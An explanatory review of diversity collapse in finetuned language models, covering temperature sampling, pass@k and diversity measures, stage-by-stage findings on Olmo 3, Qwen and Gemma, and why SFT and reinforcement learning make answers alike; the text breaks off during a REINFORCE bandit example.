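# Diversity collapse in finetuned language models, and whether a higher sampling temperature can restore varied reasoning

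## What are temperature, diversity and diversity collapse?

Diversity collapse is the loss of variety among a language model's answers to the same prompt as finetuning proceeds. Finetuning is further training that teaches a model that can only continue text to follow instructions or work through problems. It usually makes a single answer more likely to be right. But people often let a model attempt a hard problem many times and then choose among the attempts, which helps less when the answers are alike. Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, describe a collapsed model as wasting its attempts on "only a handful of guesses".

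Temperature is a setting that controls how random a model's output is. Users can change it without further training, so raising it is the obvious first remedy when answers are too similar, but more randomness also leads to more mistakes.

### How temperature changes the next token

A language model writes one token, a word or piece of a word, at a time. At each step, it uses the prompt and the text so far to compute a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the model produces an end marker. A reasoning chain, the series of intermediate steps before a final answer, can take hundreds or thousands of draws, and two attempts at the same problem diverge at the first draw that produces a different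 token.

Temperature, T, enters through the softmax. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, where the aim was to train a small network to imitate a large one, give the formula as

p_i(T) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where z_i is the logit of token i and T is normally 1. Because exp(z_i / T) is just exp(z_i) raised to the power 1/T, the same rule also works directly on the ordinary probabilities:

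p_i(T) ∝ p_i^(1/T)

Sampling at temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T, then rescales the results so that they sum to one. The table shows this for a choice among three tokens. Its last column gives the entropy, −Σ p ln p, which measures how spread out a distribution is. Entropy is zero when one token is certain and 1.10 when all three are equally likely.

| Temperature | Token A | Token B | Token C | Entropy |
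|---|---|---|---|---|
| T = 0.5 | 0.91 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.35 |
| T = 1 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| T = 2 | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 1.02 |

At T = 2, the rule takes square roots (0.84, 0.45 and 0.32) and divides each by their sum. Token A is seven times as likely as token C at T = 1, 49 times as likely at T = 0.5, and about 2.6 times as likely at T = 2. The ranking of the tokens never changes, but a higher temperature gives the lower-ranked tokens more probability. The least likely token gains the most in proportion. At T = 2, C's probability roughly doubles, while B's grows by about two fifths. The formula doesn't take meaning into account, so if B opens a sensible alternative method and C is a blunder, a higher temperature makes both more likely.

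### The base model and the stages of finetuning

A base model is a model trained only to predict text. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a recent example from the Allen Institute for AI, which was trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens in its main round of training. The institute released checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) from every stage of development, so outsiders can measure how each stage affects the variety of the model's outputs.

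Supervised finetuning (SFT) is further training on example answers. For each example, training raises the probability of every token in the answer, given the prompt and the tokens before it. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) reports that SFT for Olmo 3 Think, the version of Olmo 3 that reasons at length before answering, used about 2.3 million reasoning chains written by other models.

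Direct preference optimization (DPO) works on pairs of answers to one prompt, of which a person or another model has preferred one. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, define the loss for a prompt x, a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l as

−log σ( β log [π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log [π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)] )

Here π is the model in training, π_ref is a frozen reference copy (usually the model after SFT), σ is the logistic function, and β sets how strongly training keeps the model close to the reference. Minimizing the loss makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, relative to the reference. The loss gives the most weight to pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order.

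Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model on its own answers. The model samples several complete answers, called rollouts, for each problem, a program checks them, and training favors the ones that earned a reward. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) introduced the name for a method that gives a reward only when the check confirms the answer, as it can in mathematics or for precise formatting instructions. Developers often add a KL penalty, which grows as the model moves away from a reference model. Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 Think both went through SFT, DPO and RLVR, in that order. The Olmo team also applied RLVR directly to the base model, producing the RL-Zero family.

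### One attempt and many

The simplest score is pass@1, the probability p that a single sampled answer is correct. It gains nothing from variety. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k independent samples is correct:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 0.2, at least one of ten attempts succeeds 89% of the time. For any one problem the formula depends only on p, so diversity collapse affects the result by changing p. A model that always gives the same answer has a p of either 0 or 1 on each problem, so extra attempts change nothing. Suppose one model solves each of two problems half the time, while another always solves the first and never the second. Both average 50% at pass@1, but at pass@10 the first model averages 99.9% and the second still averages 50%.

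The true success rate p is not observed directly, so pass@k has to be estimated from samples. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, point out that putting the observed success rate into the pass@k formula gives too low a figure on average. With a true p of 0.5, two samples and k = 2, this method gives 0.625 on average, but the correct value is 0.75. They instead draw n samples, count the c correct ones, and compute the probability that k samples picked from the n without replacement would all be failures, C(n−c, k) / C(n, k). One minus that probability is an unbiased estimate of pass@k.

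Pass@k requires a way to recognize a correct answer among the k, such as a test suite or a proof checker. Without one, the usual substitute is majority vote, which picks the most common final answer. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) sampled up to 40 reasoning chains per question in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. On arithmetic problems, majority vote beat greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token, in all four models they tried, and accuracy kept improving with more chains.

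Voting helps when the wrong chains are spread over enough different answers that the right one is the most common. If 40% of a model's chains reach the right answer and the other 60% split evenly over three wrong ones, a large vote will almost always be right, even though most single attempts are wrong. If the 60% all give the same wrong answer, the vote will almost always be wrong. Karouzos and colleagues observed this on TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around popular misconceptions, where voting over 16 samples did worse than a single greedy answer for every model. On algebra problems, they compared two models that were each about 49% accurate. The model whose correct answers were twice as varied gained 15% from voting, and the other gained 7%. This comparison is only suggestive, because the less varied model was run with its reasoning suppressed, which it had not been trained for.

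### Ways of measuring variety

Peeperkorn and colleagues (2025) stress in *Mind the Gap* that diversity is a property of a set of outputs, not of a single answer. The hard part is deciding when two outputs count as different. For example, suppose pens cost 3 dollars each, and Ana buys 4 in the morning and 6 in the afternoon. How much does she spend? A model might produce these four chains of reasoning:

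- Chain A: 4 × 3 = 12 and 6 × 3 = 18, so the total is 12 + 18 = 30.
- Chain B: The morning's pens come to 4 × 3 = 12 dollars. For the afternoon she pays 6 × 3 = 18 more, and 12 + 18 makes 30.
- Chain C: 4 + 6 = 10 pens, and 10 × 3 = 30.
- Chain D: 4 + 6 = 10 pens, and 10 + 3 = 13.

Chains A and B use the same method in different words, while chain C reaches the same answer by a different method. The three chains therefore contain one distinct final answer but two distinct sequences of calculations. Dang and colleagues counted both in 100 sampled chains per problem from GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems where almost every step is a single arithmetic operation. Distinct sequences of calculations are harder to count in a geometric proof or an essay.

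N-gram variety can be measured without any knowledge of the task. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words or tokens, and the usual score divides the number of distinct n-grams in the set by the total number. By this score, much of B would count as new relative to A. Embedding distance is meant to measure differences in meaning. A separate model maps each text to a vector, so that texts with similar content have vectors pointing in similar directions, and the score is the average distance over all pairs. The two scores can move in opposite directions. Karouzos and colleagues compared Olmo 3 Think with its base model on story writing. The finetuned model used a wider vocabulary but wrote more uniform stories, with n-gram variety rising from 0.23 to 0.80 and embedding distance falling from 0.54 to 0.20.

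Average distance has a drawback of its own, in that it flattens out as variety grows. For sets made of two, four and eight equally large groups of identical items, the average dissimilarity is 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875. The Vendi score, which Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, adapted from ecology, gives 2, 4 and 8. To compute it, fill an n × n matrix with the similarity of every pair of items (each item has similarity 1 with itself), divide by n, find the eigenvalues λ_i, and take

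exp( −Σ λ_i ln λ_i )

The Vendi score is an effective number of different outputs, from 1 when all are identical to n when none resemble each other. If a similarity function rates A and B as identical and every other pair as completely different, the four pen chains score 2.8 rather than 3, because one method takes up half the set. The score depends on the similarity function, so a Vendi score computed from embeddings is limited by the quality of the embeddings.

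Entropy can also measure diversity. Some papers compute the entropy of the next-token distribution, which measures the model's uncertainty at one point in a chain, while others compute the entropy of the final answers, which measures how widely the answers spread over many chains. A model can be nearly certain at almost every token and still divide its attempts between two methods, if both methods are about equally likely at the one token where they diverge.

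These measures don't reliably detect different reasoning. In *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked 17 annotators whether pairs of correct solutions to competition problems used the same approach. Each of 80 pairs received two independent labels, which agreed for 80% of the pairs. Distances based on two-word n-grams and on embeddings often contradicted the human labels. Some were large for solutions with the same approach, and others were small for solutions with different approaches. One reason is that correct solutions share so much material, such as restated conditions and common setup, that it obscures differences in method. Light rewording could also move two solutions with the same approach further apart than solutions with different approaches. In a larger test that included measures designed for mathematics, the scores could usually distinguish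 a set with one approach from a set with two, but they were much worse at distinguishing two from three.

In *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) separate diversity into variety (how many categories a set contains), balance (how evenly its items fall among them) and disparity (how far apart the categories lie). They tested 21 embedding-based measures, and several beat average pairwise distance, the most common choice, on all three components. Their test sets held 10,000 items each, so the ranking may not carry over to 16 or 100 answers to one problem. The three components are still useful for interpreting results. For example, a model that uses one method 95 times in 100 and four others once or twice each has lost balance while keeping its variety.

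The number of ways to solve a problem also limits how much diversity any measure can detect. Lee and colleagues searched for problems with at least three distinct, workable approaches. Only 0.7% of GSM8K qualified, compared with 33% of the training problems in MATH, a competition-level set, and 49% of the harder OlympiadBench. Their filter also discarded problems with short solutions, which probably explains part of the GSM8K figure. Even so, a model using the same method every time on an easy problem may be only weak evidence that the model lacks diversity.

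### Useful variety and variety made of errors

A higher diversity score is not always better. Adding chain D, the wrong one, to the other three raises the share of distinct answers from one third to one half and the share of distinct calculations from two thirds to three quarters, but only because D contains a mistake. Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) observe in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* that, at the extreme, random tokens are useless even though they are as diverse as text can be.

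Useful variety, by contrast, consists of different routes that could be right. Shypula and colleagues measure something close to this with effective semantic diversity, the number of valid outputs with distinct meanings divided by the total number of outputs. They tested it on open-ended programming tasks. A program counted as valid if it ran without error and returned a result on every test input, and two programs counted as the same if their results always matched. In the pen problem, if we treat correct chains as valid and different methods as different meanings, adding chain D lowers the score from two thirds to one half. The choice of measure can change which model looks most varied. A base model from the Llama 3.1 family scored higher than its finetuned relatives on embedding distance, although very few of its programs were valid.

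The same distinction applies to the variety that a model loses. Karouzos and colleagues compute embedding distance twice, once over all 16 answers to a problem and once over only the correct ones. If finetuning lowers only the first figure, the model has mostly stopped making varied mistakes. If the second also falls, correct answers have become more alike, which is the loss a user would want to reverse.

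Lee and colleagues found direct evidence that using more varied approaches improves results. They built sets of solutions that were equal in size and in expected accuracy per solution, and differed only in how many approaches they covered. In all three of the small models they tested, sets with more approaches did better on both pass@k and majority vote. In a further experiment, training a model to look for several approaches helped mainly on problems where the model could carry the alternatives through to a correct answer.

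Correctness is an imperfect guide to which routes are useful. A chain that chooses a promising method but gets the last subtraction wrong counts as an error, and a muddled chain that happens to reach the right number counts as a success. Lee and colleagues read the intermediate steps by hand to exclude such cases from their annotation study, but experiments that score thousands of chains by final answer alone include them.

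## How much variety do models lose in finetuning, and at which stage?

Finetuning can remove about two thirds of the variety in a model's answers, although some finetuned models lose very little. The main Olmo 3 models lose the most variety during supervised finetuning. Several Qwen models skip that stage and lose variety during reinforcement learning instead.

### Supervised finetuning on word problems

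An early sign of diversity collapse came in 2021, when Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI finetuned a 6-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 on GSM8K for 100 epochs, or passes through the training set (*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*). With one guess per test problem, equivalent to pass@1, the solve rate rose almost continuously. With 100 guesses, equivalent to pass@100, it peaked within the first few epochs and then declined. The one-guess curve used a temperature of 0 and the 100-guess curve used 0.7, but the temperature stayed fixed along each curve, so it can't explain the decline.

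Cobbe and colleagues attributed the decline to overconfidence. After seeing the same examples many times, the model covered too few of the possible solutions. Their method needed broad coverage because a second model ranked 100 candidate solutions and picked the best. They therefore stopped finetuning the first model after two epochs, even though its single guesses were still improving.

These curves show variety only indirectly, through the solve rate, but Dang and colleagues measured it in the chains themselves. They finetuned Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, for ten epochs on 30,000 reworded training problems. At each checkpoint, they compared 100 chains per GSM8K problem by their final answers, calculation sequences and embeddings. On all three measures, the chains grew more alike as training went on. This was partly because the model made fewer mistakes, since the measures included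 wrong chains. But the model also lost useful variety, since pass@4 and pass@32 peaked much earlier in training than pass@1. Reinforcement learning didn't reliably reverse the loss. When they used it to continue training a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, pass@1 kept rising, but pass@k could still fall at larger k.

Dang and colleagues found a milder effect when they finetuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for five epochs on OpenThoughts-114k, a broader dataset of mathematics, science and coding questions with answers by DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model. They tested it on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, an American high-school competition. The answers still became less varied, but pass@16 and pass@32 kept rising, though more slowly from about the third epoch, while pass@1 improved steadily. A model can evidently become less varied and still solve more problems when given many attempts, if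 it is learning enough at the same time. This experiment used a larger model, different data and a different test from the GSM8K experiment, so we can't tell which of these explains the milder effect.

### Three training lines from one base model

Karouzos and colleagues give the most detailed account of where the loss occurs. They compared 13 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3: the base model, three stages of Think, three stages of Instruct (a version that answers without a long reasoning chain), and six RL-Zero models. The 15 tasks ranged from arithmetic and programming to summaries and stories. For each prompt, they sampled 16 outputs at T = 0.6 with top-p 0.95, which excludes the least likely tokens. The table gives the change in average embedding distance at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's value.

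| Training line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety kept at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The two supervised lines end at nearly the same level of variety. Nearly all of Think's loss happens during SFT, while Instruct has a second large drop at DPO. The 38% figure for Instruct is easy to misread because its SFT started from the Think SFT checkpoint, not from the base model. That checkpoint had already lost 62% of the variety, and Instruct's own SFT restored some of it.

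Karouzos and colleagues link this difference to the data. Think's SFT examples came from two reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, while Instruct's came from a wider mix of sources and omitted the reasoning. The explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it by training two copies of the same checkpoint, one on narrow data and one on broad data. They acknowledge that Instruct's recovery could also come from the second round of SFT itself.

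Losses varied widely between tasks. Think's loss at SFT ranged from 45% on IFEval, a set of instructions with checkable requirements, to 80% on XSum, a set of news articles to summarize. On GSM8K, DPO restored 21 percentage points of the base model's variety to Instruct, and reinforcement learning then removed 37 points. Reinforcement learning can therefore cause a large loss on one task even when its average effect is small.

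RL-Zero's 93% calls for similar caution. On GSM8K, the base model solved 56% of problems in one attempt, the six RL-Zero models between 50% and 61%, Instruct 80%, and Think 93%. The RL-Zero models kept their variety on this benchmark but hardly became more accurate, so the result doesn't show that a model can reach Think's accuracy without losing variety as Think did.

### Removed mistakes and real narrowing

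On GSM8K, the embedding distance over all answers fell from 0.172 in the base model to 0.051 in the finished Think model. Over correct answers only, it fell from 0.135 to 0.050. About 70% of the drop remains when only correct answers are counted, and the share is the same for algebra and geometry problems. In their text, Karouzos and colleagues report a somewhat lower share for mathematics, 57–64%. They report 83% on IFEval, 38% on MBPP (short Python tasks) and under 10% on HumanEval, another programming benchmark.

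The seemingly reassuring programming figures are based on text embeddings. Karouzos and colleagues also compared correct programs by their syntax trees, which describe how the code is built. By this measure, the programs became considerably more alike, with the average difference on MBPP falling from 0.93 in the base model to 0.59 in Think.

This loss of variety limits how much a model gains from extra attempts. Majority vote over 16 answers raised the base model's GSM8K accuracy from 56% to 80%, but raised Think's by only 0.4 points. Think had little room left to improve on GSM8K, so HumanEval provides better evidence. Think solved 88% of HumanEval problems in one attempt, compared with 81% for Instruct, but Instruct solved more when both had 16 attempts (98% compared with 96%).

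All of these scores describe the text a user would see. Karouzos and colleagues deleted Think's reasoning chains before comparing outputs, so two responses with similar final explanations counted as similar even if their reasoning had tried different methods. The base model has no separate reasoning section, so any working it wrote stayed in the comparison. The 62% loss therefore does not estimate how much variety Think's reasoning lost, and part of the measured gap in mathematics may come from comparing the base model's full working with Think's final explanations.

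### Suppressed reasoning and a change of temperature

Karouzos and colleagues tested whether writing a long chain of reasoning before answering itself makes answers converge. They made the Think models skip their reasoning by starting each reply with an empty reasoning section. On GSM8K, accuracy fell by 18 points, but embedding distance barely changed, from 0.051 to 0.052. Results on algebra were similar. The researchers concluded that the collapse lies in the model's weights, not in the format of its output.

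They also state that suppressing the reasoning never restored diversity, but their results for summaries contradict this. Embedding distance rose from 0.161 to 0.323 for summaries of Reddit posts, close to the base model's 0.353, and from 0.091 to 0.220 for summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles. Much of this extra variety may have been of no use, since the share of news summaries that a judge model preferred to a reference summary fell from 98% to 50%. The conclusion about weights still holds up well for mathematics, but not for every task.

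Karouzos and colleagues write in their abstract that the collapse "cannot be addressed at inference time alone", meaning by changing only how people run the model after training. Their only temperature experiment compares the base model at its recommended setting (T = 1, top-p 0.7) with the same model at T = 0.6 and top-p 0.95. The second setting lowered its embedding distance by 11% on average. This is good evidence that the choice of temperature didn't create the 62% gap, since the base model would have been even more varied at its recommended setting. But they never sampled a finetuned model at a higher temperature, so the experiment doesn't test the claim in their abstract or show how much variety that would restore.

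### Reinforcement learning and large numbers of attempts

RL-Zero's modest losses contrast with a well-known result about other models that went straight from pretraining to RLVR. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared such models with their base models, Qwen2.5 (7 to 32 billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion), on six mathematics benchmarks. Each comparison used T = 0.6 and the same prompt for both models, without worked examples.

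The RLVR models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them on every benchmark as the number of attempts grew into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9% at 128 attempts. This means that RLVR raised the chance of success on problems the model could already solve fairly often, but made success so rare on some others that even 128 attempts usually failed. Yue and colleagues also followed a model during training and saw pass@256 fall while pass@1 rose, which might indicate overtraining.

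Lucky guesses are unlikely to explain the overall pattern, although a base model with hundreds of attempts will sometimes guess the right number. Yue and colleagues read the chains for the hardest GSM8K problems that each model had solved, those with a success rate below 5%. The base model had at least one sound chain for 24 of its 25 problems, and the RLVR model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, where the counts were much smaller, the base model had sound chains for five of six problems and the RLVR model for four of six. They also report that the starting models overtook their RLVR-trained versions in programming, where passing every test by luck is nearly impossible.

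Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, reached a different conclusion. They examined three models trained with reinforcement learning, all starting from a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had learned to reason by distillation, which is SFT on a stronger model's answers, in this case DeepSeek-R1's. They also examined S1.1-7B, a model trained by SFT. The table shows the change in pass@1 and pass@10 from each starting model, in percentage points. AMC 2023 is another competition, with 40 problems.

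| Model | Training | AIME 2024, pass@1 | AIME 2024, pass@10 | AMC 2023, pass@1 | AMC 2023, pass@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | reinforcement learning | +9.0 | +0.2 | +6.1 | −1.7 |
| II-Thought | reinforcement learning | +2.5 | −3.6 | +6.3 | +0.2 |
| Open-RS3 | reinforcement learning | +1.5 | +1.5 | −0.9 | +0.4 |
| S1.1-7B | SFT | +5.7 | +13.5 | +5.8 | +9.7 |

Hochlehnert and colleagues found no consistent diversity collapse. They write that pass@k fell only when pass@1 also fell, but in their own results, pass@1 rose and pass@10 fell for DeepScaleR on AMC and II-Thought on AIME. For these two models, the benefit of training also shrank sharply between one attempt and ten, as it would if their attempts had become more alike. The evidence is weak in either direction, because one AIME problem is worth 3.3 points and the same paper documents how much scores on such small tests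 vary between repeated runs.

Their result also conflicts less with the others than it first appears. They set out to test a claim from *Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning*, an earlier workshop paper by Dang and colleagues, that pass@k drops during SFT and later reinforcement learning fails to restore it. Three of the four models are instead tests of whether reinforcement learning lowers pass@k after distillation. The fourth, S1.1-7B, resembles the OpenThoughts run. Both started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and were trained on DeepSeek-R1's chains, and pass@k rose in both. In Yue and colleagues' experiments, the base models often needed tens or hundreds of attempts to overtake the models trained with reinforcement learning, so a test that stops at ten could easily miss the effect.

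### Opening calculations on six benchmarks

Pass@k only records whether some attempt succeeded. In *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, Zhou and Li (2026) examined how attempts begin. Besides running experiments on a number puzzle, they sampled 64 chains per problem at T = 0.6 on six mathematics benchmarks and extracted the first complete calculation from each chain. The entropy of these calculations measures how varied a model's openings are. Zhou and Li also measured the share of chains with a distinct sequence of calculations, which tends to be higher when chains are longer. SimpleRL, made by applying RLVR directly to the Qwen2.5 base model, belongs to the same family of released models that Yue and colleagues studied.

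| Model (7 billion parameters) | pass@1 | pass@64 | Entropy of first calculation | Distinct sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 base | 0.379 | 0.754 | 1.063 | 0.780 |
| Qwen2.5 SimpleRL | 0.510 | 0.760 | 0.744 | 0.444 |
| Qwen distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 0.526 | 0.795 | 1.240 | 0.871 |
| Olmo 3 after SFT | 0.447 | 0.781 | 1.189 | 0.770 |
| Olmo 3 after DPO | 0.508 | 0.784 | 1.269 | 0.786 |
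| Olmo 3 after RLVR | 0.613 | 0.828 | 1.137 | 0.763 |

Direct RLVR reduced the variety of Qwen's first calculations. In the smaller model, entropy fell from 1.063 to 0.744, or from about 2.9 equally likely first calculations to about 2.1. The drop was larger at 14 billion parameters, from 1.207 to 0.711. Fewer mistakes don't fully explain the change, because the smaller model's entropy also fell among correct GSM8K chains alone, from 0.894 to 0.285.

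Between SFT and the end of RLVR, Olmo 3 gained more accuracy than Qwen did from direct RLVR, while its first-calculation entropy fell by only about 4%. Zhou and Li take this as evidence that training in stages can preserve variety. However, they didn't include Olmo's base model, so their comparison misses any loss during SFT, the stage where Karouzos and colleagues found the largest loss in both Think and Instruct. The table shows that DPO and RLVR removed little of the variety left after SFT, but it doesn't show that staged training as a whole preserved variety.

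### Why the results differ

The starting model probably explains part of the disagreement about reinforcement learning. A base model's attempts vary widely, so training has a lot of variety to remove. A distilled model may already have a settled way of working that later rewards change less. Zhou and Li tested a distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters, the same size as the starting model in *A Sober Look*. Reinforcement learning raised its pass@1 from 70% to 77% on GSM8K and from 63% to 73% on MATH500, a selection of competition problems, but pass@64 hardly changed. First-calculation entropy rose slightly on GSM8K, from 1.13 to 1.21, and fell slightly on MATH500, from 1.17 to 1.13.

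The starting model can't be the whole explanation. In their programming tests, Yue and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to models that had already been finetuned, and they still report that the starting models did better at large k. The two main Olmo lines went through the same kind of reinforcement learning after SFT and DPO, but on average Think gained a little variety and Instruct lost a little.

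Training data also affects how much variety a model loses, but the number of examples is a poor predictor of the loss. Pass@k fell most clearly during SFT when models made many passes over a single kind of problem, as in the GSM8K experiments. Training on DeepSeek-R1's answers to a broad set of questions had a milder effect. Yet SFT on millions of reasoning chains removed most of the variety from Think's final answers. Karouzos and colleagues suspect that two teachers were too few. The distilled Qwen model in the table is some evidence against this explanation, because it had only one teacher and its first calculation had one of the highest entropies. The comparison is imperfect because that model was trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, not the general base model in the first row. Still, it suggests that variety at the start of the reasoning and variety in the final answer can change differently.

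Whether a loss appears can depend on the measure. Zhou and Li sampled the smaller Qwen pair 256 times per problem on 200 GSM8K problems. The base model solved all of them at least once, and SimpleRL solved 97.5%. But the average number of distinct first calculations per problem fell from 9.0 to 2.2, and the number of distinct calculation sequences fell from about 149 to 22.

In one of their example problems, Henry meant to bake twice as many cookies as last year, baked 15 too many, dropped 5, and has 110 left. How many did he bake last year? One method is to work backwards: 110 + 5 = 115, then 115 − 15 = 100, then 100 / 2 = 50. The other is to solve the equation 2x + 15 − 5 = 110. The Qwen base model worked backwards in 10 of its 59 correct attempts. SimpleRL never did so in 64 attempts and used the equation in 53. Olmo 3 worked backwards once after SFT, eight times after DPO and six times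 after RLVR. All of these models solved the problem at least once in 64 attempts, so their pass@64 is the same.

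## Why does finetuning make a model's answers alike?

Finetuning makes answers alike mainly because the usual training objectives don't reward a model for keeping a second good answer once it has found one. Supervised finetuning raises the probability of its example answers and lowers that of all others, including correct ones. Reinforcement learning rewards any correct answer, but its updates tend to favor the correct answers the model already gives most often. A KL penalty keeps the model close to its starting point, but it can't make a rare correct answer more common relative to a frequent one, and in practice it often fails to preserve both.

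### One example answer per problem

SFT minimizes −ln p for each token of an example answer, where p is the probability the model gives that token. In the pen problem, the training set's solution might start by adding 4 and 6. For simplicity, we can treat "4 + 6" and the equally good opening "4 × 3" as single tokens and ignore all others.

| Probability of "4 + 6" | Loss | Upward push on its logit |
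|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.51 | 0.4 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.1 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

When "4 + 6" has a probability of 0.6, greedy decoding already opens with it, but the loss keeps falling until the probability reaches 1. Each training step raises the logit of the example's token in proportion to 1 − p, where p is that token's probability, and lowers every other token's logit in proportion to its own probability. Training therefore lowers the logit of "4 × 3", which is also a valid opening, as much as it would lower that of an equally likely mistake.

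Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* that minimizing the loss brings the model as close as possible to the distribution of the training examples. So the loss itself doesn't favor narrow answers. If half the examples for the pen problem opened with "4 + 6" and half with "4 × 3", the model with the lowest loss would split its attempts evenly. But a typical training set has only one or a few answers per problem, so the model with the lowest loss puts all its probability on those answers. A large model that sees the same examples many times can memorize them, while one that can't has to spread its probability over what similar problems have in common.

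### A linear classifier that becomes too confident

Dang and colleagues demonstrate this overconfidence in a much simpler model, a linear classifier. Each input is a list of 1,000 numbers drawn from one of two overlapping clouds, and the classifier has to tell which cloud it came from. It multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. The logistic function turns the score into a probability, and the classifier samples its answer from that probability, much as a language model samples a token. Pass@1 and pass@k therefore have their usual meanings.

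With so many weights, the classifier can separate its training examples perfectly. Once it does, doubling every weight doubles every score, which makes every training answer more likely and lowers the loss. No finite set of weights is best, so the weights keep growing as long as training continues, and the probabilities approach 0 or 1.

This also happens on test inputs that the classifier gets wrong. Suppose three of four test inputs have a score of 1 in favor of the right answer, and the fourth has a score of 0.5 in favor of the wrong one. The table shows what happens when all the weights grow tenfold.

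| | Small weights | Tenfold weights |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success on each of the three easier inputs | 73% | over 99.9% |
| Chance of success on the fourth input | 38% | 0.7% |
| Average pass@1 | 64% | 75% |
| Average pass@10 | 99.8% | 77% |

In the experiment, which used 400 test inputs, pass@1 kept improving while pass@k fell, and the success rates split into two groups, one near 0 and the other near 1. Dang and colleagues saw the same split in Gemma-2-2B's success rates on GSM8K, and suggest that overfitting in large models has a similar cause.

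Unlike a language model, the classifier has only one right answer and one wrong answer per input, so it can't lose variety among correct methods. Its overconfidence is also unusually easy to undo. Multiplying all the weights by ten has the same effect as sampling at T = 0.1, so T = 10 would reverse it exactly. But finetuning a language model can change some logits much more than others, and then no single temperature reverses the change.

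### Repeated epochs and narrow data

A second epoch adds no new answers and makes the old ones more likely again. This fits the GSM8K results of Cobbe and colleagues, where the solve rate with 100 guesses peaked within the first few epochs. If repetition is the problem, fresh examples should help. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) reports that in every experiment, more examples from a target distribution moved the model's diversity closer to the target's. Some models' answers started out too alike and others' too varied, so SFT on enough data can even increase variety.

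More data doesn't help if its source is narrow. *Strategically Diverse Sampling for Self-Training* (2026) notes that developers often build training sets for reasoning by sampling solutions from a model and keeping the correct ones. If the model uses one method in 90% of its correct solutions, about 90% of the set will use that method. When the set has only one solution per problem, most problems will appear with that method alone. Data from a few teacher models has the same limitation, because a student that imitates its teachers perfectly is only as varied as they are, and the teachers have usually been finetuned themselves.

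Sha, Tan and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *When Reasoning Narrows the Move*, tested the effect of narrow data directly. They finetuned Qwen3-8B on tic-tac-toe and three variants of it, where a program can find the best moves in each position. One training set gave a single best move per position, and another gave all of them. Both had the same positions and the same number of rows, so the first repeated its chosen move where the second listed alternatives.

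Models trained on one move per position became much more accurate than the original model but far less varied. When they also wrote out their reasoning, they were almost deterministic, even in positions with several equally good moves. Training on all the best moves preserved much more variety. Models trained this way were about as accurate on the training positions when they wrote out their reasoning, but often less accurate when they didn't. This is better evidence about the role of data than comparing Olmo's training lines, which differ in many other ways, but it comes from small games and mainly one model.

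### Equally good options in a bandit

Reinforcement learning doesn't train a model to copy example answers, so its tendency to make answers alike needs a different explanation. Dang and colleagues study this tendency in a bandit, a standard model of repeated choice. The learner has several good options, which always earn a reward of 1, and one bad option, which always earns 0. Each option has a logit and a softmax probability, as a token does.

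REINFORCE, the simplest algorithm of this kind, samples one option, observes its reward r, and changes the logit of each option i by

η r (1 − p_i) if i was the sampled option, and −η r p_i otherwise

where η is the step size. Suppose good options A and B have probabilities 0.5 and 0.3, and the bad option has 0.2. The table shows the possible first steps in units of η.

| Sampled option | Probability | Change for A | Change for B | Change for the bad option |
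|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | +0.5 | −0.3 | −0.2 |
| B | 0.3 | −0.5 | +0.7 | −0.2 |
| Bad | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | +0.10 | +0.06 | −0.16 |

The averages follow the formula η p_i (r_i − r̄), where r̄ is the average reward, here 0.8. A and B are equally good, but A gains more because the learner samples it more often. With η = 1, an average step raises the odds of A over B from 1.67 to 1.73.

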